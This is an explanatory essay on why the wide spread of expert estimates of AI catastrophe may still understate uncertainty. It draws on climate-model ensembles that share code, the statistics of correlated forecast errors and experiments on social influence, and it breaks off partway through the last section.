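# Shared assumptions and the spread of AI catastrophe estimates

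## What would make a spread of AI catastrophe estimates too narrow?

Thousands of people have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Most did so in surveys, some in forecasting tournaments, and a few dozen well-known scientists and executives in interviews or online posts. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), for "probability of doom". The term started as shorthand on internet forums, probably in 2009, and appeared in newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and prominent researchers began to warn publicly about AI.

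The estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. In April 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01 percent, which he considered less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts it above 99 percent within the next hundred years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three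 years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Whether the width of this range reflects how uncertain the experts are depends on how they arrived at their estimates. Readers new to the range will probably assume that it does, and may find it reassuring to think that at least one of the estimates must be right.

### Where the numbers come from

Many estimates of AI catastrophe are individual statements, often with little analysis behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, reported in IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

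The best-known series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts, which polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methodology *FAQ*. The group published the 2024 results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, reports a median estimate of 10 percent (up from 5 percent a year earlier) and a mean of 18.3 percent among the 1,580 researchers in the analysis. About a quarter gave 25 percent or more. They answered in December 2024, so their estimates don't reflect the events of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it drew the names.

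A single survey question is enough to produce nearly the full range of estimates. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reexamined the answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to the general question in the 2023 round. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the middle nine-tenths ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

Tournaments and panels require more effort from participants. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022, with 169 forecasters working through four stages of deliberation. Hadshar, who wrote an account of the tournament with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters among them. Superforecasters are generalists who made accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP),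 which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves.

A few estimates come from explicit arguments. The forecaster splits the catastrophe into steps (someone builds AI of a certain power, it pursues goals nobody intended, nobody manages to stop it), gives each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, used several such probabilities to reach 20 percent in July 2023, including a 50 percent chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or the people who control it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

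Survey results depend partly on who runs the survey. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a question close to the one used by AI Impacts, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, small changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

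### What the numbers are probabilities of

Much of the range comes from people answering different questions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say that p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction within this century. They distinguish this from the probability of extinction given the arrival of AI that can do all economically valuable work. Their definition of "existential risk" also includes futures where people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse state. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set a much lower bar for catastrophic risk, using the term once a danger affects about a tenth of the world's population and assuming that humanity can recover.

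These distinctions change the estimates a lot, even when the estimates come from one person. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the standard way of training language models on human feedback, wrote in April 2023 that he saw about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance that AI would take over. In September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Loss of control is also a different event from extinction, although the headline does not distinguish them.

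*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, uses a threshold at the lower end of severity. It counts at least a million deaths, or a financial loss of at least 100 billion dollars, as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's latest LEAP wave, run in May and June 2026 and described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included questions at two levels of severity. The table compares these estimates.

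| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No period given | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 (L.A. Times) | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Median 10% |
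| LEAP experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | By 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | For example, over a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars lost | 2025–2030, business as usual | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

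Ten percent appears repeatedly in this table, and Hinton's figure is also 10 percent. But the questions differ so much that these estimates can hardly be one judgment confirmed several times. Extinction within a decade is only one way the researchers' outcome could happen, so a person who gives it a 10 percent chance should give the researchers' outcome at least as much, and probably a good deal more. The repetition may come from shared evidence, a preference for round numbers, or people passing on a figure they have heard, and nobody can tell which from the figures alone.

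### Spread, independence and shared error

An ensemble is a set of models or estimates that address the same question and that people read together. Its spread is how far apart its members are, expressed as a range or as a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). The AI estimates are only loosely an ensemble because the questions vary so much, but people do read them together.

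The spread of a set of measurements doesn't show an error they all share. For example, five thermometers hang in a room that is exactly 20 degrees. The factory adjusted all of them to a reference thermometer that reads two degrees too high, and each also has a small flaw of its own. They read 21.7, 21.9, 22.0, 22.1 and 22.3. The average is 22.0 and the spread is 0.6 degrees, so someone who doesn't know about the faulty reference will conclude that the room is very close to 22 degrees.

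If thermometers from the same factory all read two degrees too high, those two degrees are their shared error. Averaging the readings largely cancels each thermometer's own small flaws, but the shared error remains no matter how many thermometers are added. The readings also aren't independent. Estimates are independent when knowing one's error tells you nothing about another's, and here, discovering that one thermometer reads two degrees too high tells you something about all the others.

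The thermometers in this example have so far read close together, whereas AI estimates vary widely. Suppose the factory also does sloppy work, and individual flaws shift the readings by up to eight degrees either way. A hundred thermometers will now read anywhere from about 14 to 30 degrees, a range that easily includes the true temperature. But the average will still be near 22, and a careful person who assumes the readings are independent will trust that average to within about a degree. The wide spread shows the effect of the sloppy work but doesn't reveal that the reference is faulty.

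A shared error could make the estimates too low as easily as too high, so its existence lowers the trust the average deserves without justifying a move up or down. Climate scientists have faced the same problem with their models, which share code and ideas and can therefore be wrong in the same way. AI catastrophe estimates also cannot be checked against a more accurate measure. The catastrophe will happen once or never, and until it happens nobody can measure the shared error and subtract it.

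### How a range from near zero to 99 percent could be too narrow

It seems implausible at first that the spread could be too narrow, since LeCun's estimate is close to 0 percent and Yampolskiy's is close to 100 percent. Their disagreement also looks like good evidence that neither copied from the other.

Disagreement between forecasters is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Suppose two forecasters use the same four-step argument, but one gives each step a probability of 90 percent and the other gives each 10 percent. Their final estimates will be about 66 percent and 0.01 percent, which differ by a factor of more than six thousand. If the argument omits a step, or includes one that a catastrophe would not need, the mistake affects both estimates.

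"Too narrow" can mean several things, the simplest being that the numbers span too small a range. It is hard to say this of the full range of estimates, except perhaps at the very bottom, where one in ten thousand and one in a billion both look like zero. But people usually quote a median or one group's answers, and these can be close together. Testing whether such a range is too narrow requires forecasts on questions that have since been resolved, to count how often the truth fell outside the range.

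Another possibility is that many estimates amount to only a few independent ones, which would make the centre of the range look better supported than it is. In an extreme case, Kauk put the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models learn from overlapping bodies of text, which probably include the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. If so, their agreement supports 10 percent less strongly than 241 independent judgments would.

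The models' estimates are not plain copies of one number either, since a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 percent among the cheapest models to 13.2 percent among the most expensive. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones, which could reflect better understanding or more shared training data, and the experiment could not separate the two. The experiment also provides little evidence about people, who disagree far more and have more than text to go on. Copied and independent estimates can look exactly alike, so telling them apart requires finding out where each one came from.

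Finally, the outcomes and pathways that people consider may be incomplete. Kauk asked each model to choose the most likely cause of the disaster from four options: malicious use, a competitive race, failures inside organisations, and loss of control over the AI itself. Loss of control got 88 percent of the answers. The models could not choose anything else, so their near-unanimity applies only to the ranking of these four causes and doesn't show whether the list was complete. Even careful classifications don't fit every risk neatly. Grey and Segerie sort the dangers into misuse, misaligned AI and effects on society as a whole, and then cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

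Some forecasters try to estimate the risk from what they have missed. Samotsvety (2024), a well-regarded forecasting group, estimated the probabilities of many possible precursors to existential catastrophe, not only those involving AI, and included an entry for surprises. That entry was "one of the highest probability sources of catastrophe for us", although they had tried hard to list everything that could plausibly go wrong. One of the forecasters found this worrying, arguing that probabilistic reasoning breaks down when the right categories are missing from the list. A list can also omit things that would lower the risk, such as a safeguard nobody has thought of yet. Rearranging the probabilities on a list can't reveal what is missing from it, so the evidence has to come from outside the estimates, from what the questions leave out and how past surprises arose.

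## What did climate scientists learn from models that share code and ideas?

Climate models are a useful comparison for AI catastrophe estimates because researchers can check much more about them. They can trace how code passed from one model to another and compare the models' results with about 170 years of temperature measurements. Even so, climate scientists have not settled whether the spread of those results is too narrow.

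### How climate models work and how CMIP collects them

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. It divides the planet into a grid of cells and calculates, step by step, how air, water and heat move between them. The large models behind most projections of global warming have several million lines of code, according to *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020). Many important processes are too small for the grid to capture. Clouds, for example, can be much smaller than a cell, so modellers estimate their combined effect in each cell with a simplified formula called a parameterisation. Theory and laboratory measurements tightly constrain some of these formulas, such as those for radiation. Others, such as those for the air rising in storm clouds, are based on much rougher ideas, and modellers can defend several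 formulas for the same process.

Modellers also make simplifications that they know to be false. One NASA model treats land as only 3.5 metres deep, according to Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*

Researchers often compare models' climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. One way to estimate it is to quadruple the carbon dioxide in the simulated atmosphere all at once and record the temperature change after 150 simulated years (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2024).

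Since 1995 the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has gathered results from modelling centres around the world, which run the same experiments so that others can compare them. This section discusses the third, fifth and sixth rounds (CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6). According to Hausfather's *CMIP6* (2019), modelling groups time their updates to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In principle, any centre can submit a model that meets the project's standards. Because nobody picks the models so that together they cover the uncertainty, Tebaldi and Knutti (2007) called such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity".

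CMIP was originally meant to show where climate models agreed, where they differed and which flaws they shared. Researchers later used the collection of models to measure uncertainty too. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) describe two hopes behind this use. One is that agreement between models means a result is sound. The more ambitious one is that the share of models showing an outcome approximates its probability.

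Climate scientists often treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence. In a rough survey of six leading climate journals since 1990, Pirtle and colleagues found 118 articles that did so. One well-known paper, for example, reported that 18 of 19 models predicted a drier American Southwest over the next hundred years. This reasoning goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model is false in its details, but if the models are false in unrelated ways, whatever they agree on probably doesn't depend on those details. Their agreement may instead come from a false simplification if they all share it.

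### Tracing the family tree

Some of the first evidence of dependence came from the models' output. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) compared how temperature and rainfall vary across places and over time in each model, and grouped the models with the most similar patterns. The result looked like a family tree, with models from the same institution close together, along with models that used versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of a single model. They concluded that it is not justified to assume these models are independent. Knutti and colleagues built a similar tree for the CMIP5 models in 2013.

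In 2018, Boé counted how many of the four main components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of climate models shared, and found that pairs with more shared components gave more similar results. Even one identical component had a measurable effect, and none of the four seemed more important than the others. The weak point is that he relied on version numbers to decide whether two components were the same. He counted versions 4 and 4.5 of a land model as one component, for example, and Abramowitz and colleagues doubt that modelling centres number their versions consistently.

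*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, by Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, gives the most complete family tree. It uses publications, CMIP records and modelling centres' websites to trace the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP. Kuma and colleagues had good reason not to rely on the models' output. In 2020, Remmers and colleagues built water-flow models from interchangeable parts, so they knew the true family tree, but they could not fully reconstruct it from the models' results. Kuma and colleagues concentrated on the atmosphere because clouds, which can strengthen or weaken warming as they change, are the main reason models disagree about climate sensitivity.

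The models came from 38 institutes or groups of institutes in 15 countries. In a draft of the study, the researchers sorted them into only 14 families, each descended from a single early model, and the published version has 12 main families, according to Kuma (2023). The three largest families supplied about 70 percent of the model runs (configurations of a model) in CMIP6, up from 52 percent in CMIP5 and 50 percent in CMIP3. These figures may understate how closely related the models are, since the two largest families have a common ancestor. Kuma and colleagues counted them separately because they split in the 1980s and have both become large and varied.

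Code seems to have spread largely because it was available. The largest family of models has public source code, and many European centres hold licences for the code behind the second largest. Several models with private code stayed with the centres that wrote them and a few collaborators. A family's size is therefore weak evidence of how good its models are.

Related models don't always behave alike. The six CMIP6 models descended from the British model HadAM resemble one another closely, and all six have above-average climate sensitivity. But the 17 CMIP6 models in the largest family differ widely from one another, although the family's CMIP5 members were close together. Common ancestry is a reason to suspect shared error, but we can't infer from it how large that error is.

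Pennell and Reichler tried to measure the dependence between models in 2011. They compared the errors of 24 CMIP3 models and estimated an effective number of about 8, meaning that the models carried about as much information as 8 independent ones. Each additional model also contributed less than the one before. If the estimate is right, the average of the 24 models is about 1.7 times as uncertain as the average of 24 independent models. Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CMIP5 in 2015.

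Ignoring dependence between models can also undo the benefit of choosing good ones. Herger and colleagues found in 2018 that the average of models chosen for performance alone can be less accurate than the average of models chosen at random. This can happen when the best performers are closely related, because their errors don't cancel.

### Which similarities matter

Good models should resemble one another because they all simulate the same planet, which makes independence hard to define. In 2017, Annan and Hargreaves examined what the definition from probability theory could mean for climate models. It makes little sense to require that one model's results be useless for predicting another's. If one good model simulates heavy rain over the Amazon, another probably will too, because it does rain heavily there.

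Abramowitz and colleagues expect models to agree where observations settle how a process works, and ask for independence only where observations leave it unsettled. Sharing a doubtful formula for storm clouds is a worrying kind of dependence, while sharing the standard equations of fluid motion is not.

It is difficult to check whether two models are independent, even for a single process. They can have very different formulas for it and still give the same result, because the rest of the model barely responds to that process. A poor formula can also perform well if its error cancels another elsewhere in the model. And two models can reach similar results by entirely different methods, in which case comparing their output would wrongly suggest that they share code or ideas.

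Comparing the models' errors avoids some of these problems. A model's error is the difference between its result and the measurement. Suppose each model's result equals the truth plus an independent random error with a variance of 1. The average of n models then has an error variance of 1/n, so it should converge on the measurements as n grows. Knutti and colleagues reported in 2010 that the CMIP3 average did not appear to do so.

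Shared flaws could explain that, but so could chance. The climate is chaotic, so if the Earth's history ran again from a slightly different start, warm and cold years would fall at different times. The measured climate is one of many that could have happened, so even a perfect model would not match it year by year.

Suppose the real Earth and all the models are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance v. A model's error is its own draw minus the Earth's draw, so it has a variance of 2v. Any two errors share the Earth's draw, which gives them a covariance of v and a correlation of v/2v, or 0.5. The errors are therefore correlated even though the models share no flaws. The average of the models doesn't converge on the Earth's draw, because its error variance never falls below v.

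Two research groups have proposed that independent models should show a correlation of 0.5 under these conditions. The expected correlation is closer to zero for averages over long periods, where chance matters less. Correlated errors are therefore evidence of shared flaws only if the correlation is higher than chance would produce, and the level expected from chance is hard to estimate with only one Earth to measure.

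### Does the spread understate the uncertainty?

In 2009 Jewson and Hawkins argued in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* that the spread of predictions from the CMIP3 climate models was most likely too narrow. Modelling groups had shared methods and results for many years and had tuned their models to the past climate, and nobody had tested the models on data the modellers had not already seen.

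They treat the models' predictions as correlated samples from the distribution of possible future temperatures. If every pair of models has a correlation of r, the variance between the models will on average be only 1 − r times the true variance, because whatever the models have in common moves them all together. Dividing the variance between the models by 1 − r corrects for this. The uncertainty range should be about 1.4 times as wide as the spread between the models if the correlation is 0.5, twice as wide if it is 0.75, and ten times as wide if it is 0.99.

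Jewson and Hawkins applied this formula to predictions of British temperatures from 15 models, but they had to assume the correlation because they thought it was effectively impossible to estimate at the time. They suggested it might even be as high as 0.99. By their own account, they had replaced an arbitrary widening of the range with an arbitrary choice of correlation. The formula also assumes that whatever moves the models together doesn't move the real climate with them, so it can widen the range unnecessarily when models resemble one another because they are right.

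Climate scientists proposed a way to measure the correlation. Modellers would retune their models using only the data available up to 1980, then up to 1985 and so on, and compare the resulting forecasts with what happened by 2010. This would genuinely test prediction, but with only four trials of a 15-year forecast.

Other researchers have varied a single model on purpose. In 2005 Stainforth and colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers' computers ran thousands of versions of one climate model with different values for its uncertain settings (a perturbed-parameter ensemble). The versions had climate sensitivities from under 2 to over 11 degrees Celsius, while the CMIP5 models average 3.3 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The modelling centres had evidently not explored the full range of results that their uncertain settings allowed.

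The range depends on which settings the researchers varied and how far they varied them, so the share of versions that reach 11 degrees isn't the probability of that outcome. All the versions also kept the basic structure of one model, and even thousands of them can miss results that a model with a different structure would produce. When Masson and Knutti included a perturbed-parameter ensemble in their family tree, it appeared separate from the structurally different models.

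Dependence can also make an estimate wrong without making its range too narrow. In *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2022), Sansom, Cummins and colleagues estimated future warming by combining climate models with temperature records. They used the models to identify plausible responses to carbon dioxide, then used the records to narrow these down for the real Earth. For the main analysis, they selected 13 CMIP5 models with few common components. As a check, they repeated it with all 24 models that had the necessary data, including several versions of the same models. The table shows both results for a scenario with moderate greenhouse gas emissions.

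| Result from Sansom and colleagues | 13 selected models | All 24 models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity: median and 90% range | 3.2 °C (2.1 to 5.1) | 3.6 °C (2.3 to 5.8) |
| Warming from 1986–2005 to 2081–2100: median and 90% range | 1.5 °C (1.1 to 2.1) | 1.6 °C (1.2 to 2.2) |
| Probability that warming since pre-industrial times exceeds 2 °C in 2100 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The range for future warming rose by a tenth of a degree and stayed equally wide, while the range for climate sensitivity widened. The added models included more versions of the two selected models in which carbon dioxide had the strongest direct heating effect, which helped raise the estimate. The small shift changed the probability by 13 percentage points because the best estimate for 2100 was already close to 2 degrees. Some of the added models were not near-copies of the first 13, so double counting probably doesn't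 explain the whole change.

If the IPCC's range of plausible climate sensitivities is right, the CMIP6 models spread too widely at the hot end, which means that models don't always cover too little. Their average sensitivity rose to about 3.8 degrees, and the standard deviation grew from 0.7 to 1.1. Several models lie well above the IPCC's range, which is based on several kinds of evidence. One of them, an American model called CESM2, has a sensitivity of 5.3 degrees, according to the trade publication E&E News.

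Double counting may also help explain why average sensitivity differed between CMIP5 and CMIP6. When Kuma and colleagues gave each line of descent equal weight, the difference shrank from 0.47 degrees to 0.06. But the same adjustment increased the difference in how strongly doubled carbon dioxide heats the planet before any feedbacks, so it doesn't fully reconcile the two rounds.

### Testing the spread on past climate

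A rank histogram is a chart that tests whether an ensemble's spread fits the measurements. Suppose nine models each simulate the temperature at one place. When their results are sorted from coldest to warmest, the measured temperature can fall below all nine, between any two neighbours or above all nine, which makes ten possible positions. The chart shows how often the measurement falls in each position across, for example, a thousand places.

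If the real climate behaves like one more model from the same set, the measurement should fall in each position about a hundred times, so the chart will be roughly flat. If the spread is too narrow, the measurement will lie outside all nine models too often, and the chart will be high at both ends. If the spread is too wide, the chart will be high in the middle. If all the models run warm, the measurements will cluster at the cold end. The five thermometers from the badly adjusted factory would fail this test because the true temperature would be below all five readings in every room.

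Annan and Hargreaves applied the test to CMIP3 in 2010 and found that the spread was about right for the observed climate, or slightly too wide. This is the best direct evidence against the claim that the CMIP3 spread was too narrow, and unlike Jewson and Hawkins, they did not have to assume a correlation. The models could still have shared a great deal of code, because shared features do not make the spread too narrow if the real climate has them too.

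The test has technical limits. Nearby places have similar climates, so a thousand places provide far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Models that are all too warm in one region and all too cold in another will also produce a chart that is high at both ends, so regional errors can be mistaken for a narrow spread. Abramowitz and colleagues regard such charts as a necessary but not sufficient check on an ensemble.

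A more serious limit is that modellers already know the past climate and adjust their models to match it. A good match partly results from these adjustments, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

Past temperatures also reveal only part of what determines future warming. Two models can simulate today's climate equally well, perhaps because their makers checked them against the same data, and still have very different climate sensitivities. CESM2 simulates the present climate very well, according to E&E News, but its sensitivity is among the highest in CMIP6. A rank histogram of present temperatures could look perfect even if every model made the same error about how clouds respond to several degrees of warming.

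Since nobody can measure the future, researchers sometimes use a model in place of the real Earth. They take one model out of the ensemble and treat its simulated past as the measured past. They use this past to select or adjust the other models, then check the result against the removed model's simulated future. They repeat this with each model in turn.

Herger and colleagues used this method in 2018 with a historical period from 1956 to 2013. When they selected models that matched the period's average temperature, the selection also did well in the simulated years up to 2100. The advantage from matching the temperature trend did not carry over to those years, even though the trend looks like the more natural guide to future warming.

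This method can't detect an error that all the models share. The model standing in for the Earth has the error too, so the others will appear to predict its future correctly. A shared error even makes the results look better, because it brings the models closer to one another than they are to the real Earth.

### A collection of best guesses

The philosopher Wendy Parker has described an ensemble like CMIP's as "a collection of best guesses". Each modelling centre tries to build the most accurate model it can, so the collection mostly lacks models that are less likely to be right but still possible.

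The range of results from a group of models can leave out plausible outcomes even if the models are completely independent. Thirty doctors estimating how long a patient will live might all answer between ten and fourteen months, although each believes there is a one in ten chance that the patient will die within three. The doctors may have trained at different schools and never spoken to one another, but the range of their answers still leaves out a possibility that all of them take seriously. The mistake is to ask for best guesses and then treat their range as the range of possible outcomes. Jebeile and Crucifix make the same point about climate models, whose results rarely cover unlikely but plausible outcomes, even though these can matter a great deal for political decisions.

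Unlike the doctors' answers, each AI catastrophe estimate is already a probability. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe has at least considered an outcome they think is unlikely. But the probability is usually that person's best guess, and the spread of these guesses doesn't include the other probabilities the same person would consider reasonable.

The way models are developed makes the problem worse. Tebaldi and Knutti observed that once modellers are satisfied with a model, they rarely look for other settings that fit the measurements equally well but imply a different future. Each new version builds on the last, and modellers change settings only when they see an obvious need. Tebaldi and Knutti thought the range of the resulting ensemble was probably a lower bound on the uncertainty. But new versions don't always narrow the range. The high sensitivities in CMIP6 show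 that they can also move away from the consensus.

Better-designed ensembles might help, but Parker has pointed out how hard it is to say what they should contain. The settings of a single model are numbers, and researchers can choose which values to try. But the possible structures of a model include every program that could run on today's computers, and nobody can list them all. Even with a list of plausible structures, it would be unclear which ones made up a representative sample.

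Jebeile and Crucifix suggest two ways to think about climate models and ensembles. The first treats a model as a set of interchangeable parts. Researchers could in principle build an ensemble by systematically combining different oceans, atmospheres and cloud formulas. This would at least make the sampling deliberate, but it could only use parts that somebody had already written. The second treats a model as the accumulated judgment of the people who built it, and an ensemble as a sample of modelling teams' judgments. On this view, CMIP resembles an expert survey, and a team that adopts another team's code also adopts many decisions it didn't make.

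## How much can a set of estimates tell us when its errors are shared?

A group of human forecasters can provide less information than its size suggests, just as 24 climate models can provide only as much as 8 independent ones. The simplest case takes a little algebra.

### One common error and many private ones

Suppose a hundred forecasters each estimate the year in which an AI system will first pass a difficult exam. Each estimate equals the true year plus two errors. The common error is the same for everyone, perhaps because they all read the same overoptimistic report. Each forecaster also has a private error, which is independent of the common error and of everyone else's private error. Over many such questions, both kinds of error average zero.

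Let s² be the variance of a forecaster's total error, and let r be the share of that variance that comes from the common error. The common error then has variance rs², and each private error has variance (1−r)s². Since two forecasters' total errors share only the common error, r is also the correlation between those total errors.

If we subtract one forecaster's estimate from another's, the common error disappears, because both estimates contain it. Only the private errors make the estimates differ, so the variance we should expect to see among them is

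(1−r)s².

Jewson and Hawkins used the same result to widen the range of climate predictions.

Averaging n estimates makes the private errors partly cancel, which shrinks their variance to (1−r)s²/n. It does nothing to the common error. The variance of the average is therefore

rs² + (1−r)s²/n.

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

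m = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They studied normally distributed errors and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

Suppose the correlation between forecasters' errors, r, is 0.6 and each forecaster's total error has a standard deviation of 10 years. A hundred estimates will then have a standard deviation of about 6.3 years, or 63 percent of that figure. Someone who thinks the estimates are independent will divide 6.3 by the square root of 100 and conclude that their average has a standard error of 0.63 years. The average's error actually has a standard deviation of 7.8 years, about 12 times as much. The effective number of independent estimates is about 1.7.

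Recruiting another nine hundred forecasters with the same shared error hardly improves the average. Its real error stays at about 7.8 years, but the standard error calculated as if all errors were independent falls to 0.2 years, so the larger survey is more misleading than the smaller one.

Adding one forecaster with completely independent errors would help far more, raising the effective number from 1.7 to about 2.7, but only if the average gave that person about 38 percent of the weight. In an ordinary average of 101 people, the newcomer would get about one percent of the weight, and the effective number would barely change.

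High disagreement lowers r, but it doesn't reduce the common error. If the reference at the sloppy thermometer factory from the first section is typically off by two degrees, and every individual flaw of up to eight degrees is equally likely, r is only about 0.16. A hundred of the factory's thermometers are still worth only about six independent ones.

### Why the spread cannot reveal the correlation

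If every forecaster in the example had given a date five years later, the spread would be the same. The hundred estimates with a standard deviation of 6.3 years could therefore come from any of the situations in this table, and a reader could not tell which from the estimates alone.

| Error correlation (r) | Each forecaster's total error | Spread among the estimates | Real error of the average | Effective number |
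|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 0.6 years | 100 |
| 0.6 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 7.8 years | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 20 years | 6.3 years | 19 years | 1.1 |

(All errors and spreads in the table are standard deviations.)

To estimate r, we need either the true answers to several similar questions or some knowledge of how the forecasters made their estimates. One true answer isn't enough, because if the exam forecasts turn out to be eight years too early on average, we still won't know whether a shared error of that size is typical or rare.

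Economists have long used disagreement between forecasters as a measure of uncertainty, and they can check it against outcomes. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, split forecast errors into common and individual parts, much as the model above does. They show that the uncertainty of a forecast equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks to the whole economy. An unforeseen financial crisis, for example, would make everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction, even if nobody reasoned badly or copied anyone else.

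Lahiri and Sheng tested this on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an American survey that asks economists for probabilities as well as single predictions. The probabilities show how uncertain each economist is, so Lahiri and Sheng could compare that uncertainty with the disagreement between economists. The results supported their argument that disagreement is a good substitute for uncertainty only under some conditions, which depend on how stable the economy is and how far ahead the forecasts are made. A longer forecast leaves more time for common shocks to build up. AI forecasts often cover decades in a field that changes quickly, and these are poor conditions for inferring uncertainty from disagreement.

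Agreement between experts isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels of at least ten experts, who had answered 586 questions with known answers. For each question, the experts gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the truth. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the truth on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be the more accurate members of panels that were accurate overall, but the less accurate members of inaccurate panels. Someone who doesn't yet know the answers can't tell which kind of panel they are looking at.

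Knowing the experts' sources can show where to expect a high correlation. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu treat an expert's judgment as a weighted average of pieces of evidence plus random noise. They find that the correlation between the pieces of evidence has the largest effect on the correlation between experts' judgments. Suppose one expert looks only at a company's sales and another only at its profits, and the two figures have a correlation of 0.8. If neither expert makes random mistakes, their judgments will also have a correlation of 0.8, even though they share no evidence.

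In the same model, careful experts agree more than careless ones because they add less noise. Some correlation between judgments is therefore a sign of competence, as it was for climate models. This is why Cooke insists on comparing the experts' errors. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier research that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, but they study how similar judgments are, so these figures don't necessarily measure shared error.

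### What happens when forecasters see one another's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Zurich in which 144 students answered factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students took part in groups of twelve, sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. After each round, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and neither for the rest. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

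When the students could see other people's answers, their own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average (on a logarithmic scale, which suited these questions better) did not become significantly more accurate. As the range of answers narrowed, the correct answer went from being near the middle of the range to being nearer its edge, and sometimes fell outside it.

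In terms of the model, seeing other answers reduced the private errors and left the common error roughly where it was. This raises r. It also fits an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the average + variance among the individuals.

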